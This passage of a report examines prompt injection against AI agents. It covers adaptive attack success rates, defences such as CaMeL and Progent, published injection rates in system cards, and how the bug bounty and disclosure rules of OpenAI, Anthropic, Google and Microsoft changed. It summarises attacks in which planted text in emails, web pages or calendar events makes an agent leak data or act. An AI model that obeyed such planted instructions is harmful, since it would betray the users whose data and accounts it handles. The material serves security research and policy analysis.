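Part of that rise comes from having 64 tries instead of one, and the formula above helps to separate the effect of repeating attacks from the effect of revising them. GPT-5.5's starting rate was 0.49%, so repeating the same attacks 64 times could have raised it to about 27% at most. Revising them must account for much of the rest. Sonnet 5 started at 2.05%, and repetition alone could have raised its rate to as much as 73%. It reached only 31%, so all the attacks seem to have failed on many of its tasks. The attacker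 also got Sonnet 5 to change something in an application much less often (8%) than to give a false answer (41%).

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) covers about ten defences for agents that operate web pages. Adaptive attacks compromised the defended agents about 92% of the time on average. On one type of agent defended by SnapGuard, a fixed attack succeeded 16% of the time, but the adaptive version succeeded 81% of the time.

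A company that tests its model with a weak attack can overestimate the model's safety. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) compared two attack programs on the same 80 scenarios. An existing public program broke 2 of them, while the researchers' own program broke 6 with only 25 queries to the model.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

If no defence reliably stops a model from following planted instructions, a developer can assume that some will succeed and restrict what happens next. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built a system that does this, CaMeL, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in 2025. CaMeL develops Willison's 2023 proposal to use one model that can act and a second that only reads.

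Suppose Mara asks her assistant to send an invoice to the address in a client's latest email. With CaMeL:

1. The first model sees only Mara's request. It writes a short program that finds the email, gets the address from it and sends the invoice there.
2. The second model reads the email and returns the address. It has no tools, so instructions hidden in the email can't make it do anything else.
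3. Conventional software runs the program. It keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.
4. Before the invoice goes out, the software checks that record against a set of rules. If the address came from a stranger, it can block the message or ask Mara.

The hidden text can't add a step to the plan, because the first model wrote it without access to the email. The text can still make the second model return a false address, so the check in the last step matters. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence.

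That modest loss on a benchmark may be larger in practice. Somebody has to write the rules, and if they are too strict, Mara will get so many questions that she stops reading them. CaMeL also can't stop a planted sentence from making a summary false. It suits jobs that a model can plan in advance, so it is less suited to coding agents, which have to read files and error messages to decide what to do next.

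Researchers at companies including IBM, Google and Microsoft and at universities including ETH Zurich set out six simpler defences in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025). In the strictest, the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. In another, it commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside text. All six make an agent less flexible so that untrusted text can't trigger a harmful action.

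The experimental evidence for controls outside the model is promising but thinner than the evidence against the other defences. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one such control, Progent, which checks an agent's actions against a set of rules. Without Progent, attacks succeeded 58% of the time in a simulated Slack account and 19% of the time in a simulated bank. With it, the average success rate was 4.2% for standard attacks and 2.6% for an adaptive attack. The researchers warn that they used a single weak attack on a single weak model, so the low rate may be due as much to the attack as to Progent.

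Nasr and colleagues did not include CaMeL among their 12 defences, and five of the ten researchers who wrote the CaMeL paper also worked on that study. These five had seen the other defences fail, so they had good reasons to look for a different approach, but they also had an interest in the comparison. CaMeL's guarantees come from its rules, which outsiders can examine directly. Those guarantees hold only if the developer writes the rules correctly, and the researchers who bypassed Microsoft's and Anthropic's allowlists showed how easily developers get such rules wrong.

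### Whether products followed

Several companies now also assume that an injection may succeed, as in OpenAI's link check, Anthropic's proxy for Cowork and Microsoft's blocking of images. But individual reports explain these measures better than the experiments do. Microsoft, for example, restricted Bing Chat's images in 2023, two years before CaMeL, after Rehberger reported a leak. Anthropic's advice to contain an agent first and train it second came in 2026, after both design papers, so either the reports or the experiments could have influenced it.

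The products also only partly follow the principle. OpenAI separates ChatGPT from SearchGPT, the model that reads web pages, much as CaMeL separates its planning model from its reading model. In CaMeL, the planning model never sees what the reading model returns, but ChatGPT sees SearchGPT's summaries, and Tenable used them to get past the separation.

### Injection rates in system cards

Companies have changed more visibly in what they publish. By January 2025, OpenAI was including injection rates in system cards, the documents in which companies describe their safety tests of new models. In its card for Operator, its browsing agent, OpenAI reported that attacks worked in 62% of test scenarios without safeguards and 23% with them. In February, Anthropic published its own rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which resisted 74% of attacks when operating a computer and 88% with added safeguards.

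Google published comparable figures in its research on Gemini 2.5 that year. SecurityWeek reports that one adaptive attack on an email assistant succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Google runs such attacks on many conversations that the attacker hasn't seen, which makes them harder to pull off than those in Gray Swan's competition.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave more useful detail about the risk of prompt injection than earlier cards had, with separate rates for each type of product, number of attempts and level of safeguards. The earlier cards had also quantified the risk, although VentureBeat wrote that nobody had done so before the Opus 4.6 card. The table includes some of the new card's rates alongside later ones from OpenAI.

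| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own test, per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own test, per attempt | 2.87% |
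| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own test, per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's collected attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's collected attacks, within 15 attempts | 8.5% |

A customer who saw only the coding result for Opus 4.6 would think Anthropic had solved the problem. The computer-use results also show why the formula gives only an upper bound. If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, but about a fifth of the attacks still failed after 200 attempts.

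The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and are a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 8.5% allows 15 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's identical score in the 2025 competition was a rate per attempt, so Astra is much harder to attack than Gemini. However, Gray Swan had collected those 1,810 attacks in earlier rounds, and nobody revised them to beat Astra. BrowseSafe++ shows how much such revisions can matter.

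Improvement also varies within a model family. Cross (2026) reported GPT-6 Sol's score in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. If OpenAI used the same test for both models, attacks succeed against Sol about 14 times as often as against Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages count successes in OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a real breach.

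Besides the low rates for Claude Opus 4.7 described earlier, Anthropic recently reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. Each company still chooses which tests to report, so customers can't easily compare models from different companies. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models score too well on them, which is sensible but makes long-term comparisons harder.

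### Where inside and outside overlap

Nasr and colleagues include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Dziemian and colleagues include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and AI companies sponsored their competition. Many of these people are not outside researchers under this report's definition, at least when they test their own employer's models. The competition's participants are closer to outsiders, though they competed for prizes that the companies helped fund.

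Company involvement could have biased the results. Anthropic and OpenAI helped design the competition's scenarios, and their Claude and GPT models did best. But Amazon also helped design the scenarios, and when Gray Swan replayed the successful attacks on every model, 51% worked against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, compared with 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. Participants also didn't know which model they were attacking. Google employees co-authored a study that broke Google's own filter.

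Credit for a particular improvement is harder to assign. Since at least July 2026, OpenAI has used an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find injections and train its models against them. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an early version found a "novel class" of attack based on fake reasoning, which worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Fake reasoning had also been the most successful of 27 strategies in Gray Swan's competition in late 2025, and OpenAI employees co-wrote the paper on the competition. The competition's attacks were indirect and GPT-Red's were direct, so OpenAI may have discovered the weakness independently. Or it may have learned of it from participants' attacks on its models, which Gray Swan had passed on.

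## What the bug bounty rules say and how they changed

Companies publish their bug bounty rules and often date them, so outsiders can trace changes in the rules more easily than improvements in a model. In 2023 OpenAI excluded most reports about a model's behaviour. By 2026 both OpenAI and Google were explicitly offering money for prompt injections that steal data, and Anthropic had dropped a request that researchers keep quiet even about flaws it had fixed. The companies seldom explained these changes. Google credited researchers' feedback for one, but government commitments and the large number of AI-written reports better explain others.

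### OpenAI's exclusion and its exception

OpenAI opened its bug bounty on 11 April 2023, two days after Rehberger reported the image leak. OpenAI (2023) offered $200 for minor findings and up to $20,000 for exceptional ones. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, the rules excluded issues with "the content of model prompts and responses" unless they had an "additional directly verifiable security impact". OpenAI explained that model safety problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

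That description fits most jailbreaks, but the image leak seems to fit the exception. Anyone could verify that a stolen conversation had reached a stranger's server, and OpenAI could stop the leak by changing its web page. The written rules could therefore cover data theft by injection. OpenAI's refusal came from its decision to treat image display as a feature. But Rehberger had reported the leak before the bounty opened, so OpenAI's staff may never have compared his report with the new rules.

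OpenAI also restricted what researchers could publish. TechTarget describes a ban on disclosing submitted flaws, while Pringle (2023) describes a narrower rule requiring researchers to keep the details confidential until OpenAI's security team authorised their release. Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, told TechTarget that the requirement was "shortsighted", because the public should hear about dangerous flaws that a company chooses not to fix. The image leak soon became an example of such a flaw.

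In November 2025, OpenAI published a more permissive rule in a policy on CVEs. It asks researchers to keep quiet "while we are working on a fix" and promises to agree on a publication date with them afterwards (OpenAI, 2025). Taken literally, the rule lets researchers publish if OpenAI decides against a fix, which would address Moussouris's main objection. However, the bounty has its own terms, and OpenAI may hold paid researchers to stricter rules.

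Under the same policy, most ChatGPT flaws are unlikely to get a public record. OpenAI generally won't reserve a CVE for a flaw on its own servers, whereas Microsoft promised in 2024 to assign CVEs to critical flaws in its cloud services. OpenAI's policy also covers only flaws found outside its standard internal security processes, although CISA wants companies to assign CVEs to flaws their own staff find.

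### The Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI made a bigger change on 25 March 2026, when it launched a second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for harmful flaws that may not count as security vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2026) lists "third party prompt injection and data exfiltration", which covers text that reliably hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. Jailbreaks are still outside the programme, though OpenAI runs occasional private bounties for some of them, such as those involving biological risks.

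In May 2024 OpenAI closed Rehberger's report on ChatGPT's memory as a model safety issue. Since March 2026, a report with that label can earn money under the new programme if the researcher recommends clear steps for fixing the flaw. OpenAI "cannot reward requests for general product improvements", according to the rules quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. These conditions favour reports about an open exfiltration channel, which engineers can close, over reports that a model is easy to fool.

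How OpenAI classifies a report still affects how much it pays. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives a maximum of $7,500 for the newer programme, while DIGIT reported at the time that the older security bounty paid up to $100,000. OpenAI may move reports between the two programmes, so a report of a serious theft could still earn the higher sum, but researchers can't count on that. The gap may have widened since. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the new maximum, for exceptional critical findings, in November 2026. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also planning an AI-powered "security sprint" with outside researchers.

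### What the 50% threshold leaves out

To qualify for the Safety Bug Bounty, an injection must work at least 50% of the time. Suppose the stranger's email to Mara gets her client's bank details out in 30% of attempts. A researcher who reported this attack would miss the threshold. Yet if the stranger sends five emails and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83, or 83%.

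| Success rate per attempt | Meets the threshold | At least one success in 5 attempts | At least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No | 5% | 18% |
| 10% | No | 41% | 88% |
| 30% | No | 83% | 99.9% |
| 50% | Yes | 97% | Over 99.9% |

Assuming independence may overstate the danger to Mara, but the harm an attacker can do with many targets doesn't depend on that assumption. If the email works on 30% of the people who receive it, a stranger who sends it to 1,000 accountants can expect to steal from about 300 of them. The threshold therefore excludes some attacks that could do a lot of harm.

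OpenAI has a practical reason to want reliable attacks, because its staff need to reproduce a flaw to study it and repeat the attack after a repair to see whether it still works. An attack that works 1% of the time takes about 300 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success, while one that works 30% of the time takes only nine runs for a 96% chance. The need to reproduce attacks therefore justifies some minimum success rate, but not one as high as 50%.

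A reviewer can also misjudge whether an attack meets the threshold. OpenAI's announcement does not set a number of trials. If a reviewer runs each attack ten times and requires five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 50% will fail 38% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% will pass 15% of the time.

Google has paid less for less likely attacks. In March 2025, its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* based rewards on an attack's impact and probability. A high-impact attack earned up to $13,337 if its probability was high and $1,337 if it was low. Google's definition of probability was broader than a success rate and included what the attacker needed beforehand and whether the victim would notice. OpenAI could do the same and pay less for an attack that works 30% of the time.

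OpenAI could also judge the exfiltration channel separately from the injected text. While Radware's early attacks on Deep Research were still unreliable, the agent could already open addresses containing private data. A researcher who had stopped at a 30% success rate would have found the same gap, and OpenAI could have closed it with the same repair. The threshold encourages researchers to keep improving an attack before they report it, which delays the report and makes the injected text more dangerous. It will also become harder to meet as models get better at resisting injections, even if the channels stay open.

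OpenAI may make case-by-case exceptions to reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have specific remedies. Reviewers could use that provision to reward an unreliable attack that exploits a serious leak, but researchers have no assurance that they will.

### Anthropic's rules on publishing

HackerOne keeps dated versions of the disclosure rules that Anthropic (2026) has posted there since August 2024. The rules were originally for a vulnerability disclosure programme, which accepted reports but did not pay for them. Anthropic moved reporting to a public bounty programme on 7 May 2026.

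| Date | Rule on publishing | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2024 | No discussion of flaws, "even resolved ones", without consent | Earliest version in the history |
| 3 September 2024 | Researchers need "prior written approval" | Excludes adversarial testing of models |
| 14 February 2025 | Supports the right to publish, but researchers wait for "prior written notice" | Encourages reports to other AI companies |
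| 7 October 2025 | Same | Researchers give Anthropic rights to use their reports |
| 23 February 2026 | Same | Anthropic may close false or theoretical reports written by AI |
| 7 May 2026 | Supports the right to publish, but researchers wait for "written confirmation" | Public bounty replaces the programme |

The August 2024 rule is poor evidence of what Anthropic wanted. It has a section headed "Brand Promise" and calls the company "Anthropic (VDP)", as if somebody had put the programme's name into a standard form. Anthropic replaced it within a month. The September version is much more specific to the company, so it is a better starting point for judging how much Anthropic's rules changed.

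The February 2025 version was more favorable to researchers. Anthropic said it supported their right to publish and asked only to coordinate the timing. It also promised never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. Without that promise, someone like Rehberger, who often finds the same leak in several products, would worry that warning Google might break his agreement with Anthropic.

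The practical change was smaller, because researchers still had to wait for Anthropic to write to them before publishing, and Anthropic set itself no deadline. A researcher who followed the rule and got no answer could never publish. The public bounty keeps this condition. It also affects legal protection, because Anthropic offers safe harbor only to people who follow its policy.

Anthropic does set a deadline when it reports flaws to others. It uses Claude to find flaws in widely used open-source software and tells the maintainers privately (Anthropic, 2026). On 16 November 2026 it cut the time it allows before publishing from 90 days to 30 for high- or critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) presents this as a response to AI-enabled discovery of flaws.

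Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, now get a month to deal with a serious flaw, while Anthropic can take as long as it likes over a flaw in Claude. This difference is hard to defend. Attackers can also use AI to search Anthropic's products for flaws, so the company's argument for shorter deadlines applies to its own flaws.

### The $100 rule and the public bounty

Anthropic's public bounty has an unusual rule that pays $100, "at our discretion", for reports "that lead to updating documentation to describe security risks". The sum depends on how Anthropic responds to a flaw, regardless of its severity. If Anthropic warns users about a dangerous flaw instead of fixing it, the researcher gets $100 and users have to protect themselves.

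The rule still gives researchers more than Google did, which offered nothing for the data theft it listed as a known issue in Antigravity. It also gives people a small reason to report risks that a company can explain but not fix. But it pays the same for a minor omission in the documentation as for a serious flaw that the company could have fixed. Anthropic had paid Guan the same amount before these rules became public, so it may already have been using such a rule privately.

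Other provisions affect researchers who test coding agents:

- Anthropic treats flaws in its GitHub Actions as "non-core" unless they affect a more important product. It does the same for products in preview or beta during their first month, which is when researchers often find the most obvious mistakes.
- If users let Claude Code edit files without asking, Anthropic holds them responsible when other software then runs those files.
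- Anthropic was preparing a broader repair for ways around Claude Code's permission prompts. It still welcomed reports about them but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates.

The last provision is a sign that Anthropic was moving from fixing individual flaws towards fixing the whole class of them. Having received many similar reports is a likely reason, since Anthropic expected more, but the company doesn't say whether outsiders or its own staff found the first flaws.

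Anthropic doesn't mention prompt injection in its public bug bounty rules. It limits the programme to vulnerabilities in its "infrastructure and code" and excludes problems with "model content and responses". Data theft by injection usually involves both. In October 2025, Anthropic admitted that it had wrongly closed Rehberger's report on Claude's file uploads. It didn't add that correction to the next version of its disclosure rules or to the public bounty, so a new reviewer who read only the rules could make the same mistake.

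### Google's and Microsoft's programmes

Google published criteria for AI flaws on 26 October 2023. The March 2025 version covered prompt injections that the victim couldn't see and that changed the victim's account or property. It also covered injections into tools whose answers led to decisions directly affecting users. An attacker can steal data without changing an account, so a leak like Bard's might have qualified only under a general category for other valid security issues. Google had already excluded flaws it knew about, so its later refusal to pay for Antigravity's known issues followed existing practice.

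In October 2025 Google moved AI flaws into a separate programme with higher rewards. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists up to $20,000 for flaws that let an attacker change a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Gemini. Flaws that let an attacker steal sensitive data earn up to $15,000, both in flagship products and in the next tier, which includes the coding agent Jules. Bonuses can raise the top payment to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

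Google excludes prompt injections that only make a model produce bad content, but it pays for reports of some harms an injection can cause. SecurityWeek's report that prompt injections were out of scope is therefore easy to misread. *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes one of Google's own examples of a qualifying flaw, an injection that summarises a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Judging an injection by the harm it causes is clearer than asking whether it is a "safety" or "security" problem, because a reviewer only has to check what happened to the victim.

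In 2025, Microsoft refused to pay Logue for reporting a Copilot leak because the product was outside the scope of its bug bounty. ITPro reports that Microsoft has since widened the bounty to cover third-party code and all of its own products, including those that never had a bounty. Under that rule, Microsoft could no longer reject a report like Logue's solely because of the product involved.

| Programme | Date of rules | Data theft by injection | Reward |
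|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI bug bounty | 11 April 2023 | Accepted only with a verifiable security impact | $200 to $20,000 |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | 25 March 2026 | Accepted if it works at least 50% of the time | Up to $7,500 |
| Anthropic disclosure programme | 3 September 2024 | Not mentioned | None offered |
| Anthropic public bounty | 7 May 2026 | Not mentioned | $100 if only the documentation changes |
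| Google abuse programme | As of March 2025 | Possible under a general category | $100 to $13,337 |
| Google AI programme | October 2025 | Accepted | Up to $15,000 before bonuses |
| Microsoft bounty | Widened by 2026 | Copilot in scope after the widening | Refused one Copilot report in 2025, paid for another |

### What prompted the changes

Google's 2025 programme has the best-documented link to outside researchers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google developed it from the feedback of researchers in the earlier programme. According to TechRadar, Google's staff also admitted that the scope "wasn't always clear". Google's examples include an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and an earlier demonstration had used a poisoned calendar event to open smart shutters and turn off lights. Google may have based its example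 on that attack, though its staff could easily have thought of it themselves.

The researchers who influenced Google may have been a small group. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only AI event in Tokyo that April, which produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. By October, Google had paid a little over $430,000 for flaws in AI products, according to SecurityWeek. If that total includes the Tokyo rewards, nearly all the money went to people Google had invited to one event.

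Google (2023) presented its 2023 criteria as part of the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made at the White House that July. It began its explanation of the scope with a report by its own red team, the staff who attack Google's systems to test them. Rehberger had reported the Vertex AI and Bard leaks in the preceding two months, so the timing would also fit a response to him, but Google's stated reason is better evidence. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* also cites the White House commitments, along with a G7 code of conduct, as the background to the company's 2024 bounty of up to $15,000 for jailbreaks.

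OpenAI opened its first bug bounty three months before the White House commitments, so they can't explain it. Outsiders had asked for one. SC Media reports that after somebody found more than 80 unreleased ChatGPT plugins, the researcher Gal Nagli offered on Twitter to help OpenAI catch such problems if it paid for reports. OpenAI had probably begun negotiating with Bugcrowd before his offer. Still, researchers did want a bounty, since OpenAI paid for 14 flaws on the first day, at an average of $1,287.50 each.

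OpenAI's 2026 programme closely matches what outsiders had been reporting. It covers indirect injection, data theft and agents connected to other services, all of which Radware had used in ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent the year before. But OpenAI names no researcher in the announcement, and it had launched several agents that made these risks harder to ignore. A company that sells a browsing agent would need a rule on injection even if nobody had attacked the agent. The reports may have influenced which flaws OpenAI listed, but the evidence doesn't show that they did.

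The cause of Anthropic's changes is even less clear. Anthropic began supporting publication in February 2025 but gave no reason. The dispute over Rehberger's Claude report can't have prompted that change, because Anthropic closed the report eight months later. Anthropic opened its public bounty three weeks after Guan published "Comment and Control", which was enough time to add a rule but probably too little to set up the whole programme.

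Companies have also tightened their rules because outsiders sent too many poor reports. AI has made it easy to write a plausible report about a flaw that doesn't exist. Anthropic introduced its rule against such reports in February 2026. In July GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private programme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty (Arntz, 2026, *Google pauses open source bug bounty program after rise in AI submissions*). The connection between outsiders' actions and the new rules is much clearer here than in most of the other changes, because the flood of reports directly affected the people who had to read them. The tighter rules may hurt careful researchers, especially newcomers whom companies don't yet know well enough to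 invite.

### When decisions differ from the rules

Researchers can't reliably predict from published rules how a company's staff will treat a report. Google's payments, for example, became no easier to predict when it first published criteria for AI flaws. It paid for Rehberger's Vertex AI report, which it had accepted before publishing the criteria, but not for the Colab report he sent a month after they appeared. The Colab leak's lower risk may explain the difference.

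The companies' totals don't show how often this happens. OpenAI's security bounty program had paid rewards for 409 flaws by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. To tell whether staff apply the new rules on injection consistently, outsiders would need to know how many injection reports OpenAI received, how many it rejected and why. For the 50% threshold, they would need to know how many reports failed it and whether OpenAI fixed the leaks anyway.

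## Surveys of disclosure policy and the legal position of researchers

In 2025, more than a third of AI vendors had no public way to report a flaw, and fewer than one in five mentioned AI flaws in their reporting rules. Many of those that did mention them promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, but some companies reserve the right to decide who did. Academics have proposed stronger legal protection and shared reporting systems since 2024. Companies have adopted parts of these proposals but mostly still decide who qualifies for protection.

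### How many vendors accept reports of AI flaws

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the reporting rules of 264 companies that build AI products. They took the names from lists kept by the market research firm Gartner, then searched bounty platforms, the web and the companies' own sites.

| What the company offered | Share of the 264 |
|---|---|
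| Bug bounty | 40% |
| Disclosure policy without payment | 16% |
| Only a contact address | 8% |
| No channel found | 36% |

The team may have missed a few contact addresses, but a researcher with a flaw to report would probably have missed them too. Companies that make their own models did best, with 8% lacking a reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies that make data science platforms.

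Only 48 of the companies mentioned AI flaws. Their policies accepted prompt injection ten times and excluded it four times. They accepted unauthorised access to data all nine times it came up, but jailbreaking only three times out of eleven. The wording of a report can therefore affect whether a company accepts it. Most companies recognise it as a flaw when an AI assistant sends a client's bank details to a stranger, but some will reject the report if the researcher writes only that the assistant obeyed a planted prompt.

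Only ten of the 264 companies had policies that accepted such reports, but other companies would probably handle them under their general rules. The maker of the coding tool Cursor, for example, patched a prompt injection flaw even though its policy didn't mention AI flaws. Another 49 companies whose policies didn't mention AI flaws took reports through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which had added these flaws to their own categories.

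A good policy does not guarantee a good response. Piao and colleagues counted Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face among the nine companies that most actively supported reports of AI flaws. By the end of that year, each of the three had rejected a report of a working data leak or left one unanswered. These cases became public because they went wrong, so they don't prove that the survey misjudged the three companies. But a researcher would have been unwise to rely on the written policy.

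The team also traced 205 AI-related changes in company policies between 2018 and August 2025. Companies made most of them from 2023 onwards, generally after academics had published attacks and the press had reported incidents. Pressure from outsiders could explain this timing, but so could the fact that many companies were launching their first chatbots in those years and hadn't needed rules for AI products before. The survey can't separate these explanations.

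The survey also seems to have an early date wrong. It lists the software company Asana as accepting reports of "prompt injection" in 2020, two years before Willison coined the term. Asana may have added the rule later to a page that kept its original date.

### Lawsuits, prosecution and closed accounts

Researchers who test a product without permission take a legal risk. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how that risk arises under US law, which governs many of the largest AI companies.

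The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses its computers without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. Suppose a researcher opens an account with Mara's vendor, sends it an email containing planted instructions and asks the assistant to summarise the email. The researcher has permission to use the account, but if the terms of service forbid attempts to trick the assistant, the vendor could argue that the test exceeded that permission. How courts would apply the law to attacks on AI models is complicated.

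Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical protections that control access to copyrighted work. A researcher who bypassed such protections in an AI assistant's software to see how it filters links could violate this rule even without sharing any code. The Copyright Office can recommend exemptions, and some already cover security research. In 2023 a petitioner requested another for research into bias in generative AI.

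In October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for this kind of AI research, and the Librarian of Congress, who has the final say, agreed. The Office reasoned that researchers' main obstacle was the platforms' control over accounts, which an exemption wouldn't change. This reasoning suggests that people who only type prompts seldom break the copyright rule, which is mildly reassuring, but it gives them no defence if a company argues otherwise. Researchers who study data theft are better placed than those who study bias, because research on data theft looks more like the security research that existing exemptions cover.

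Both laws also carry criminal penalties. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged", but this policy could be withdrawn by a later administration and doesn't stop companies from suing. A wilful violation of section 1201 can be a crime if the person acted for commercial advantage, so a security firm that finds flaws to attract customers has more reason to worry than an academic does.

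The disputes with Rehberger, Guan and PromptArmor were about classification, payment and public notices, not lawsuits. But when The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to produce its evidence. The newspaper was an opponent in court, not a security researcher, so OpenAI might treat a bug report quite differently.

Companies can close an account much more easily than they can sue. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts over public-interest research. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't check whether each suspension was unfair. The exception is the case of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, who showed that the image generator Midjourney could reproduce copyrighted pictures. Midjourney suspended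 Southen repeatedly without warning, and Southen lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. A permanent ban would end the work of someone like Rehberger, who retests the same products for years.

### What a safe harbor covers and who judges good faith

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024. They found no legal protection for outside testers at Google, Inflection or Midjourney. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research, and each reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Cohere allowed attacks on its models if testers reported harmful output immediately. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney let users appeal a suspension.

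The paper proposed a legal safe harbor to protect researchers from lawsuits and a technical one to protect them from account suspensions. The technical one would include an appeal if a company's systems suspended an account by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, stay away from other people's data and usually wait 90 days before publishing. They could register a project in advance, so that staff could check a suspicious account against the list. The paper suggested that universities or a national research body vet the applicants, because a company might favor researchers who were unlikely to embarrass it.

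In late January 2024, before the paper came out, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft. Few other cases link a change in a company's written rules so directly to outsiders, although the account comes from the people who asked for the change. They thought the new wording still left some doubt about which activities it protected. They had also emailed OpenAI to ask whether its usage policy exempted research, and got no reply.

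Anthropic's public bounty rules of May 2026 show how much of the proposal a company can leave out.

| Proposed in 2024 | Anthropic's rules in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| No lawsuit over good-faith research | Promised, with conditions |
| Research counts as authorised under computer misuse law | Not stated |
| Terms that forbid testing don't apply to the research | Not stated |
| Company speaks up if someone else sues the researcher | Not stated |
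| No penalty for the researcher's account, and a right of appeal | Not stated |
| Company isn't the only judge of good faith | Anthropic decides in its "sole determination" |
| Covers unwanted model behaviour as well as security | Model content is out of scope |

Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its guidelines, but one guideline requires them to comply with all applicable laws. This makes the protection partly circular, because researchers most need it when it is unclear whether a test was legal. The 2024 proposal avoids this problem by having the company declare the research authorised, which removes the main ground for a claim under computer misuse law.

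Anthropic has adopted something close to registration. Researchers must open accounts with a HackerOne email address and include their HackerOne username in the requests they send. This lets staff tell researchers from attackers, unless an attacker also joins HackerOne. With this system, Anthropic would give up little by promising not to suspend registered accounts.

A company has a reason to keep the final decision on whom to protect. If it promised to protect anyone who met a fixed list of conditions, a thief might technically meet them. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection would depend on what the person actually did, which a court could examine afterwards. An outright thief would fail that test, but cases are harder when researchers found a genuine flaw and looked at more data than they needed to. A company that has just suffered an intrusion is a poor judge of those cases.

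Standard wording would spare researchers from studying each company's promises. HackerOne has a general safe harbor that companies can adopt and a separate one for AI research. The entries for both are blank in its record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy. Several unrelated entries are also blank, so this doesn't show that Anthropic refused either safe harbor. But the policy's text offers no legal protection designed for AI research.

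### One report for several companies

Legal protection doesn't help a researcher who doesn't know where to send a report. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by many of the same researchers, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a way to share reports among all the companies affected. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turned the proposal into a working system.

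They began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems, including those of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and several public databases of AI incidents. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Some of the experts were security researchers, who tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found.

The team found five problems:

- Many AI researchers didn't know that the reporting channels existed.
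- The systems disagreed about which flaws they accepted and what to call them.
- Forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, and most still left out details that staff need, such as the exact version of the model.
- Recipients rarely passed reports on, so a researcher with a flaw that affected several companies had to contact each one.
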